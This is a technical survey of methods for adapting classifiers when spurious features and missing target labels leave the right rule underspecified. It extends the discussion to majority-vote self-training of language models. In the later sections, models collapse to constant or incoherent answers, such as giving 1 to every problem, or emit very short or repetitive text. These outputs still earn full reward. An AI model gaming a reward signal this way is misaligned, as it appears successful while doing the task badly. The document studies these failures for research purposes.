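With $l = 2$, the two features are independent on the target, and each of the combinations $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ has probability 1/4. Once the target sample contains all four, only the weights $(1, -1)$ fit the pseudo-labels, so the target head is identical to the source head and the cycle loss is zero. A sample of $n$ examples misses any given combination with probability $(3/4)^n$, so the method finds $l = 2$ with probability at least $1 - 4(3/4)^n$, which is 98.7 per cent for $n = 20$.

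The proof depends on the preference for small weights. The source head $(1, -1)$ fits the all-zero pseudo-labels for $l = 3$ as well as $(0, 0)$ does, and its cycle loss is zero. If the target head started as a copy of the source head, gradient descent would leave it unchanged, and the cycle loss would not penalize the wrong rule.

The check's result also depends on which inputs the target lacks. A source label is non-zero only if $x_1^2 \neq x_2^2$, and then $x_1^2 \neq x_3^2$ too, which never happens on the target. The target head therefore never trains on the kind of source input on which it fails. In the other world, where every correct target label is 0, a head trained on the correct labels would fail on the source in the same way, so the check would exclude the right rule.

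### The colour rule passes the check

For the coloured shapes, a target head trained on the colour rule's pseudo-labels learns to classify by colour, so it makes no mistakes on the source. The cycle loss is zero for both the colour rule and the shape rule, so minimising it does not favour either one.

This happens whenever the target contains every kind of source input and the target head fits its pseudo-labels. A source solution labels those inputs correctly, so the target head learns the right answers for the source even if the pseudo-labels are wrong on other target inputs. Liu and colleagues' premise that bad pseudo-labels will not transfer back to the source is therefore false in general.

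Their expansion-based guarantee is consistent with this failure. Let $f_s$ be the source model and $f_t$ the model trained on its pseudo-labels. If the two disagree on at most a fraction $c$ of the target, then under $(q,\epsilon)$-constant expansion

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f_s) \;\leq\; \mathrm{err}_S(f_t) + c + 2q + \frac{\rho}{\min\{\epsilon, q\}} ,$$

where $\rho$ bounds the share of inputs, in an equal mixture of source and target, that have a neighbour to which $f_t$ gives a different label. For the colour rule, the first two terms are zero. If only nearly identical pictures are neighbours, $\rho$ is zero as well. But the isolated blue circles then rule out any $q$ below 1/4, so the bound is at least 1/2, which is the colour rule's actual error. If recoloured copies are neighbours, the colour rule gives different answers to neighbours everywhere, so $\rho = 1$ and the bound provides no information.

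The inequality holds for any two classifiers that satisfy its conditions, with or without a cycle loss. The theorem gives conditions under which cycle self-training succeeds, but not a reason for it to do better than standard self-training.

### Tsallis entropy and the results on VisDA-2017

Cycle self-training also changes the entropy term, because a wrong prediction is difficult to correct once ordinary entropy minimisation has pushed it close to certainty. *Tsallis entropy* has a parameter $\alpha$ that adjusts this pressure:

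$$S_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, the probability that two labels drawn independently from $p$ differ. With two classes and a top probability of 0.6, raising that probability lowers ordinary entropy and the $\alpha = 2$ measure at almost the same rate, 0.41 and 0.40 per unit. At a top probability of 0.99, ordinary entropy falls at a rate of 4.6 and the $\alpha = 2$ measure at 2.0. A larger $\alpha$ therefore still discourages uncertain predictions but pushes confident ones less strongly toward certainty.

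The procedure chooses $\alpha$ with another reverse test. At the start of each pass through the data, it tries values from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. For each value, it trains a source head, uses that head to label the target, and trains a target head on those labels. It keeps the value whose target head has the lowest loss on the source.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on VisDA-2017, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The last column gives the total variation distance between the pseudo-label and true class proportions.

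| Method | Target accuracy (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 64.9 | 0.26 |
| FixMatch with Tsallis entropy | 73.4 | 0.18 |
| Cycle self-training without Tsallis entropy | 70.1 | 0.16 |
| Cycle self-training with ordinary entropy | 74.5 | 0.20 |
| Cycle self-training | 77.5 | 0.12 |

Both changes help, but the entropy term contributes more. Adding it to FixMatch gains 8.5 points, while using the cycle loss without the entropy term gains 5.2 points over FixMatch. The distance in class proportions kept falling during cycle training, and when it is 0.12, accuracy can be at most 88 per cent.

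These results are useful for comparing the parts of the method, but they date from 2021 and are weak evidence of how current networks perform on the benchmark. They also do not show that the cycle loss removed a spurious feature.

### Contrastive pretraining before self-training

If the first model's pseudo-labels are too poor for self-training to repair, an engineer can try starting from better features. *Contrastive pretraining* learns features from unlabelled inputs. It makes altered copies of each input and trains the network to give similar features to copies of the same input and different features to copies of different inputs. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) pretrain on source and target inputs together, train a classifier on the source labels, and then self-train on the target.

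They explain the benefit with a simple model in which the label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The signal part of the input equals $\gamma y$ along a fixed direction and has noise only in other directions, so a rule that uses this direction can classify every source and target example correctly. The spurious part consists of $d_{\mathrm{sp}}$ numbers that all equal $y$ on the source but are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}$ on the target.

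A linear classifier trained on the source uses both parts, with weights in the ratio $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{sp}}}$. Its target accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{sp}}}\;\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. In the main example, $\gamma = 0.5$, $d_{\mathrm{sp}} = 20$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}} = 1$, which gives 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

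Self-training from this classifier makes it slightly worse. Nearly all its pseudo-labels follow the sign of the spurious noise, so training on them increases the spurious weight. When that weight dominates, the signal weight's proportional growth rate is, to first order, $\gamma^2/\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}^2$ times that of the spurious weight. This ratio is a quarter in the example, and because the procedure rescales the weights to a fixed norm after each update, the signal weight gradually disappears. Garg and colleagues prove that self-training ends near 50 per cent accuracy when $\gamma$ is small enough relative to $\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}$, and close to 100 per cent when $\gamma$ is at least as large as $\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}$.

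Contrastive pretraining alone is not enough either. The augmentation multiplies each number in the input by its own random factor between 0 and 1, so it doesn't indicate which feature is spurious. The learned features still include both parts, but they amplify the signal because the spurious numbers are correlated with one another only on the source and are noise on the target. A head trained on source labels still uses what remains of the spurious part, so its target accuracy is better but still imperfect. That accuracy is high enough for self-training to move the weight onto the signal, and the two methods together classify almost every target example correctly.

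The pretraining theorem requires a lot of target noise in the spurious part and a convenient direction for the signal. More basically, it assumes that the true rule uses the feature that forms two separate clusters on the target. In the stipulated world, the signal does this and the spurious feature does not. But a rule that uses only the sum of the spurious numbers also fits the source perfectly. If that were the true rule, the unlabelled data would look the same, and the combination would be right on only about half the target. Two-valued colour and shape form equally clear clusters, so if the augmentation treats them alike, this method gives no way to choose between them.

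Garg and colleagues also tested the combination on eight datasets. They trained their networks from random weights and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source data. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Source training only | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Nonliving26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
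| Entity13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

Combining contrastive pretraining with self-training gave the best results on every dataset, beating contrastive pretraining alone by 5.2 points on average. When labelled and unlabelled data came from one distribution, self-training added only 0.8 points to contrastive pretraining. When pretraining left out the unlabelled target inputs, the combination did only about as well as contrastive pretraining alone on both domains.

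Garg and colleagues separated the two effects by freezing each network's features and training new heads on them. When trained on target labels, heads on contrastively pretrained features were about 14 points more accurate than heads on features without that pretraining, so pretraining had improved the features themselves. Self-training barely changed the accuracy of heads trained on target labels, but it brought heads trained on source labels closer to that upper limit. This supports their explanation that self-training mostly helps the classifier use features that pretraining has already made available. However, the datasets contain many kinds of shift, so the gains don't directly measure how often the method drops a spurious rule.

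### Training rules that disagree

Another approach is to learn several source solutions and decide between them afterwards. DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several heads. Each head must fit the source labels, while a penalty encourages the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the target. The full loss is

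$$\sum_i L_S(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. In the second term, it compares how often the two heads make each pair of predictions with how often they would if they were independent. The optional last term keeps each head's class proportions on the target near a chosen distribution $p(y)$, so that a head cannot satisfy the penalty by giving every target input the same label.

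For the coloured shapes, the colour rule and the shape rule are the only pair of source solutions that are independent on the target, so only this pair has no penalty. With two heads, the method should therefore find the two rules the engineer needs to compare. Lee and colleagues prefer independence to maximum disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature.

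Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do use disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model $h_1$ in the usual way and then trains a second model $h_2$ to fit the source while disagreeing with $h_1$ on the target. For two classes, the loss for each target input $x$ is

$$A_x(h_1,h_2) = -\log\big(p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x) + p_1(1\mid x)\,p_2(0\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' class probabilities. If $h_1$ gives a red square a probability of 0.9 for "circle", the loss is 1.71 when $h_2$ does the same and 0.20 when $h_2$ gives 0.9 to "square". Training both models at once proved unstable, so Pagliardini and colleagues train them one after the other.

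Their justification assumes that at least one rule is optimal on both source and target. The target error of $h_1$ is then at most its largest disagreement with any other source solution. For the colour rule, this limit is 1/2, which is the rule's error if shape determines the label. An engineer can therefore treat disagreement as a sign that a model may be wrong. Averaging the models' predictions has a similar effect, since the average is uncertain wherever the models disagree.

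To choose a rule, DivDis ranks the target examples by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the most disputed ones, 16 by default. For the coloured shapes, one labelled red square would be enough. If the better of two heads is right on 80 per cent of disputed examples, labelling 16 of those examples at random will identify it more than 99 per cent of the time. A person could also look at maps of the image regions each head relies on, which requires no target labels, but they must know which region should matter.

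Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled waterbird appeared on water and every labelled landbird on land. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained models. Using target labels to choose the better of those two models raised the result only to 36.0 per cent. The labels helped little because neither model had learned a good alternative to the background.

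DivDis exceeded 75 per cent accuracy on pairs of digits and vehicles, where the vehicle determined the label and the digit was spurious, while ordinary training did no better than chance. One target label was enough to select the right head. On Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, DivDis reached 90.4 per cent, compared with 67.7 for pseudo-labelling, 71.0 for FixMatch and 86.7 for Noisy Student. DivDis had the advantage of using a few target labels to choose its head.

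The method did much worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. A rival method reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6 per cent when they tuned it without them. The model's two heads can differ on many features in a photograph of a face, and a few labels cannot help if neither head has learned the right one. If the correct feature still correlates with the spurious one in the target data, the independence penalty may push a head away from the correct rule.

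More recent work mostly uses disagreement to estimate a model's error or detect a shift. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a 2023 method that derives error bounds from disagreement on unlabelled data, and a 2025 refinement by Mishra and Liu that gives less conservative bounds where source and target overlap. The paper also shows that the loss in one shift-detection method is inconsistent, meaning that minimising it does not necessarily produce the greatest disagreement. This is a serious fault for error bounds, because a search that misses the source solution most different from the current model makes that model look safer than it is.

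### Constraints on class proportions

The optional term in the DivDis loss can also be used as a remedy on its own. *Class-balanced self-training* selects pseudo-labels separately for each class, so that easy classes do not crowd out difficult ones. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues on VisDA-2017 with the larger ResNet-101, it reached 76.4 per cent, against 70.7 for FixMatch and 81.7 for cycle self-training. The method targets the missing classes on that benchmark.

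Such constraints assume that the engineer knows the target's class proportions, at least roughly. For the coloured shapes, knowing that half the objects are circles excludes the two mixed rules, which predict 75 and 25 per cent circles, but it does not exclude the colour rule. In the quadratic network, knowing the stipulated target proportions would identify the right rule, although the source proportions favour the wrong one.

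### Distributionally robust training

An engineer who doubts the pseudo-labels can prepare for several possible labellings at once. *Distributionally robust* training defines a set of plausible target distributions and minimises the loss on the worst of them. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build this set from $K$ classifiers, each trained on a different source. If $\hat p_k(\cdot \mid x)$ contains the class probabilities from classifier $k$, they solve

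$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\bigg[\sup_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_1} \ell\Big(f_\theta(z'),\; \sum_{k=1}^K \beta_k\, \hat p_k(\cdot \mid x)\Big)\bigg].$$

The sum is a soft pseudo-label that combines the predictions of the $K$ classifiers. The weights $\beta_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and a second bound, $\epsilon_2$, limits how far they can be from equal. The feature vector of target input $x$ is $z(x)$.

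In each update, the algorithm first moves the target features, within a distance $\epsilon_1$, in the direction that increases the loss. It then gives more weight to the source classifiers with which the current model disagrees most. Finally, it adjusts the model to reduce the resulting loss. Moving the features guards against errors from a small or unrepresentative target sample, and changing the weights guards against trusting the wrong source.

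Kim and colleagues use a single source in all their experiments, despite the paper's title. They draw ten random subsamples from it, each a fifth of its size, and train a classifier on each. They argue that some subsamples may resemble a particular subpopulation by chance. This can help only if the source contains examples that contradict the spurious rule. If every source circle is red, every subsample supports the colour rule, and if all ten classifiers follow colour, mixing them only combines colour rules.

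Their tests on spurious correlations do include such examples. They divide each dataset into four groups by label and spurious attribute, use three groups as the source and keep the remaining minority group as the target. The table gives target accuracy in per cent. In Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour is the spurious feature. STAR and ATDOC are the pseudo-labelling baselines.

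| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| ATDOC | 47.3 | 31.8 | 3.1 |
| STAR | 49.8 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Robust method, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Robust method, tuned with a few target labels | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| GroupDRO, trained with target labels | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that wrong pseudo-labels spread their errors during training. Consistent with this, the two baselines improve little or not at all on source training, and on CelebA both do worse. The robust method does far better on Waterbirds and CelebA, even without target labels for tuning, but it still gets more than nine in ten examples wrong on Coloured MNIST. GroupDRO, which balances performance across groups, reached 73.1 per cent there with labelled target data, so the task is not impossible.

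The high scores are harder to interpret because each group combines one label with one attribute, so all the target examples in a dataset have the same true label. A model that always gave that label would score 100 per cent. High target accuracy therefore shows that a model has stopped following the spurious feature on this group, but not whether it can still tell the classes apart in a mixed population.

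Kim and colleagues also limited the unlabelled target data when adapting between digit datasets. This task is much easier with plenty of data, and in 2021 Liu and colleagues reached 98.2 per cent when adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. With only ten unlabelled target examples per class, STAR reached 66.8 per cent and ATDOC 59.1. The robust method, using classifiers trained with STAR, reached 91.3 per cent, or 85.1 when Kim and colleagues tuned it without target labels.

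Several different sources would provide better evidence than random subsamples, and a few varied sources can be more useful than many similar ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of circles are blue in data from one factory and 20 per cent in data from another. The colour rule's error rate then differs between the factories, while the shape rule makes no mistakes in either. But if all circles are red in both factories, the second factory's data adds nothing. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves more generally that if the spurious feature's relation to the label does not vary detectably between sources, the features that remain reliable can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

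The table compares the remedies by what they assume about the target and where they are known to fail.

| Method | What replaces the missing labels | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle self-training | The assumption that wrong pseudo-labels produce a classifier that fails on the source | The colour rule passes when the target contains every kind of source object |
| Contrastive pretraining, then self-training | The assumption that the signal feature has clearer structure on the target than the spurious one | Colour and shape are equally clear, so the method cannot choose between them |
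| DivDis and D-BAT | A few target labels or human judgement, provided one of the learned rules is right | DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0 per cent on CelebA |
| Class-balance constraints | Approximate knowledge of the target's class proportions | The colour rule predicts the correct proportions |
| Distributionally robust training | The assumption that some mixture of the source classifiers is close to the right rule | Accuracy on Coloured MNIST was at most 7.5 per cent |

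## Does the same failure appear when language models train on their own answers?

The same failure partly appears when language models train on majority votes among their own answers. For a single problem, this training usually strengthens whichever answer was already most common, right or wrong. It is harder to tell whether it also preserves a spurious rule, because researchers rarely know which rules fit the data that a language model learned from. The model can also fail in a new way, by ending up giving the same answer to every problem.

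In *majority-vote self-training*, a model samples several solutions to an unlabelled problem, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The vote is repeated each time the problem comes up in training, so the pseudo-label can change.

Suppose a model samples 16 solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12. Nine solutions end in 15, four in 12 and three in other numbers. A common algorithm computes each solution's *advantage* by subtracting the average reward from that solution's reward. Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

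| Final answer | Samples | Advantage with the majority label | Advantage with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 9 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| 12 (correct) | 4 | −0.56 | +0.75 |
| Other wrong answers | 3 | −0.56 | −0.25 |

Training on the majority label therefore makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, and the next vote will probably favour 15 by a wider margin. Once all 16 solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer changes the model. A model that gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem is at a fixed point, much like a classifier that trains on its own predictions.

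He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse this process for one problem. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training continued to the optimum with the pseudo-label held fixed, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

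With $\beta = 1$, the probability of answering 15 would rise from 0.56 to 0.78, then to 0.90 and 0.96. A real update covers only part of each step. He et al. prove that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes, but it can change even when the model starts out right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in training when correct answers lose their majority, after which the reward makes them less likely.

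He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, the model's answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it on three sets of problems with the answers withheld: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 from DAPO, a more difficult collection. In each update, the model produced 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. They then measured its accuracy on separate competition problems.

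Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's on all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched the peak from training on the true answers. With DAPO, accuracy initially rose just as fast but peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 per cent of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers continued to improve.

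As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward rose suddenly towards its maximum. After 1,200 updates, the model produced incoherent text and gave the answer 1 to every problem. Because the reward measures only agreement between solutions to the same problem, this model receives the same reward as one that solves every problem correctly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

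The final answer can collapse while the reasoning is still sound. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science problems. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers received the full reward.

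This failure differs from the one on the coloured shapes, where the final model follows the same rule as the first. A model that answers 1 to everything has abandoned most of its original answers. Standard self-training also keeps the source labels in its loss, and a constant answer would fit those labels badly. Shafayat and colleagues used no labelled examples in training, only a weak penalty for departing from the original model.

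Fixing the pseudo-labels in advance prevented the collapse. The original model voted once on every problem, and those votes served as the labels throughout training. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with changing labels. If the fixed labels for two problems are 15 and 7, a model that answers 1 to both gets no reward. But wrong labels are never corrected during training, which makes the method more like standard self-training, which tends to preserve the first model's mistakes.

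Two other measures helped. Shafayat and colleagues found that a labelled sample of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to tell when to stop training, near peak accuracy. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the model's accuracy or, without labels, by the size of the majority among its answers. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with true answers. Collapse may still occur with longer training.

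Rewarding confidence directly can produce other degenerate outputs. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every added token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with a reward based on the difference from a uniform prediction. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

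### Gains despite wrong labels

The results are better when a model trains on the small set of questions it has to answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which applies majority voting to the unlabelled test questions. The model samples 64 solutions for each vote and trains on 32 of them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of single answers before and after training on each benchmark separately. AMC is another mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a sample from MATH, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

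| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks other than the one it trained on. The gains were smaller where the model initially knew less. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent on the easiest level of MATH-500, but only from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent on the hardest.

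After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This could not have happened if training had only strengthened the initial majority answer on each problem. Zuo and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to the difference between label accuracy and reward accuracy. On AIME 2024, only 37 per cent of the initial majority labels were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong and the wrong answers are widely scattered, most of them differ from the majority answer and correctly receive a reward of 0.

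The 92 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because only about 13 per cent of the model's answers were correct before training. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87 per cent of the time without teaching the model anything. When the majority answer to a problem is wrong, all the positive rewards still go to that answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. A training update combines gradients from many problems and changes parameters that all the problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and errors on different problems can cancel out.

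The cancellation is easy to show for random errors. If each true reward $r$, either 0 or 1, has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r .$$

Subtracting the average removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The expected update is then $1-2\varepsilon$ times the correct one, which is smaller but has the same direction as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

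Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority labels with updates from true labels on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between the two updates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, which was indistinguishable from 1, the value for identical directions. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update increased the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them.

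The benefit also reached problems outside the training data. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 updates, it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as fresh samples from the original model would correct by chance. True labels still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for majority labels.

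An experiment by He and colleagues seems to support this explanation. They chose 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The pseudo-labels soon became wrong on all of them and stayed wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. However, part of such a gain may have little to do with the labels. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier findings that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

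The evidence on fixed labels is mixed. Wilson and colleagues looked at individual updates and found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed and fresh labels led to similar final accuracy over a long training run, where fixed labels have the advantage of preventing collapse.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

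He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, with 600 updates each time. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. This would be odd if training on each problem only strengthened the majority answer to that problem. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, while a large one changes its behaviour as a whole.

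Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives a threshold from a simplified model with two possible answers, + and −. Let $z_i$ be the logit for + on problem $i$, and let $p$ be the corresponding probability. With three samples per vote, the average push towards the majority is $F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$. If $N$ problems share one parameter that moves all their answers in the same direction, then

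$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ measures the influence of the shared parameter, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term strengthens each problem's own answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because training returns to each problem less often. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared parameter.

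If half the problems favour + and half favour −, the shared push starts at zero, but random sampling soon creates a small imbalance. The imbalance grows while the probability of the models' preferred answers is below about 79 per cent, and shrinks once it is higher. With more problems, the probability takes longer to reach that level, so the imbalance has more time to grow.

Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at roughly

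$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\!\big(F^*/F(a)\big)} ,$$

where $a$ is the initial size of the logits and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. For illustration, take $\lambda = 0.1$. If the preferred answers start with a probability of 62 per cent, the threshold is about 500 problems. If they start at 73 per cent, it is about 4,500.

Initial confidence could explain why training on the easiest third of DAPO did not collapse for Shafayat and colleagues, even though that subset contains about 5,800 problems. Other evidence suggests that the threshold depends on the model. In experiments by He and colleagues, a base Llama model collapsed within 40 updates and a base Qwen model within 200, while a Qwen model further trained on reasoning remained stable.

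Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory predicted individual runs less well, because the connections between problems changed during training. Rewarding the model for varied answers stopped it from settling on a single one, but another collective collapse followed and accuracy still fell.

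### Testing for a spurious rule

Wilson and colleagues directly tested errors that follow a shared rule by reversing about 20 per cent of the true rewards for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they chose the solutions at random, the update kept its direction. When they marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31 per cent of the rewards this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

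Length here has the same role as colour in the earlier example, because the errors depend on a feature that all the problems share. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of problems with wrong labels. As the batch grows, the ratio between the misdirected part of the update and the correct update approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}} ,$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct gradient on one problem. The terms $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors, and the correct gradients, align across problems. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and they cancel. If they follow a common rule, no batch size removes them.

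Wilson and colleagues imposed the length rule themselves. The errors of real majority votes on mathematics problems were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards. But over nine successive updates, they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where many errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception.

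More votes cannot solve that problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error into two parts. The first arises because a limited number of samples may not show which answer the model gives most often, so more samples reduce it. The second remains when the most frequent answer is wrong, and it generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, which is the same obstacle as with the worker who sorts objects by shape or colour. The paper's method therefore addresses only the first part, and it matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

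An outside check can supply the missing information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote, so a wrong answer can lose even if it is common. He and colleagues also recommend rewards based on running programs or checking formal proofs, because those checks do not depend on the model's existing predictions.

A wrong majority answer may only mean that the model can't solve the problem, so it isn't enough to show underspecification. To show that self-training preserves a spurious rule, researchers would need labelled data that two rules fit equally well, a model that has learned the wrong one, and unlabelled examples on which the rules disagree. None of the majority-vote experiments by Zuo, Shafayat, He, Wilson and their colleagues sets up such a tie between rules, and none tests a defined domain shift. A new benchmark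 may differ from a language model's training data, but without a known source distribution we can't say which features now relate differently to the correct answer.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which studies training that makes a model's answers more consistent, constructs a dataset that could test for this failure. It keeps only positive restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that do not, 4,038 in total. A model can fit these reviews by judging the sentiment or by checking for a mention of ambiance, and it learns to associate ambiance with a positive review. Another 4,279 reviews break this pattern, so comparing accuracy on them before and after self-training would show whether the spurious rule had become stronger or weaker.
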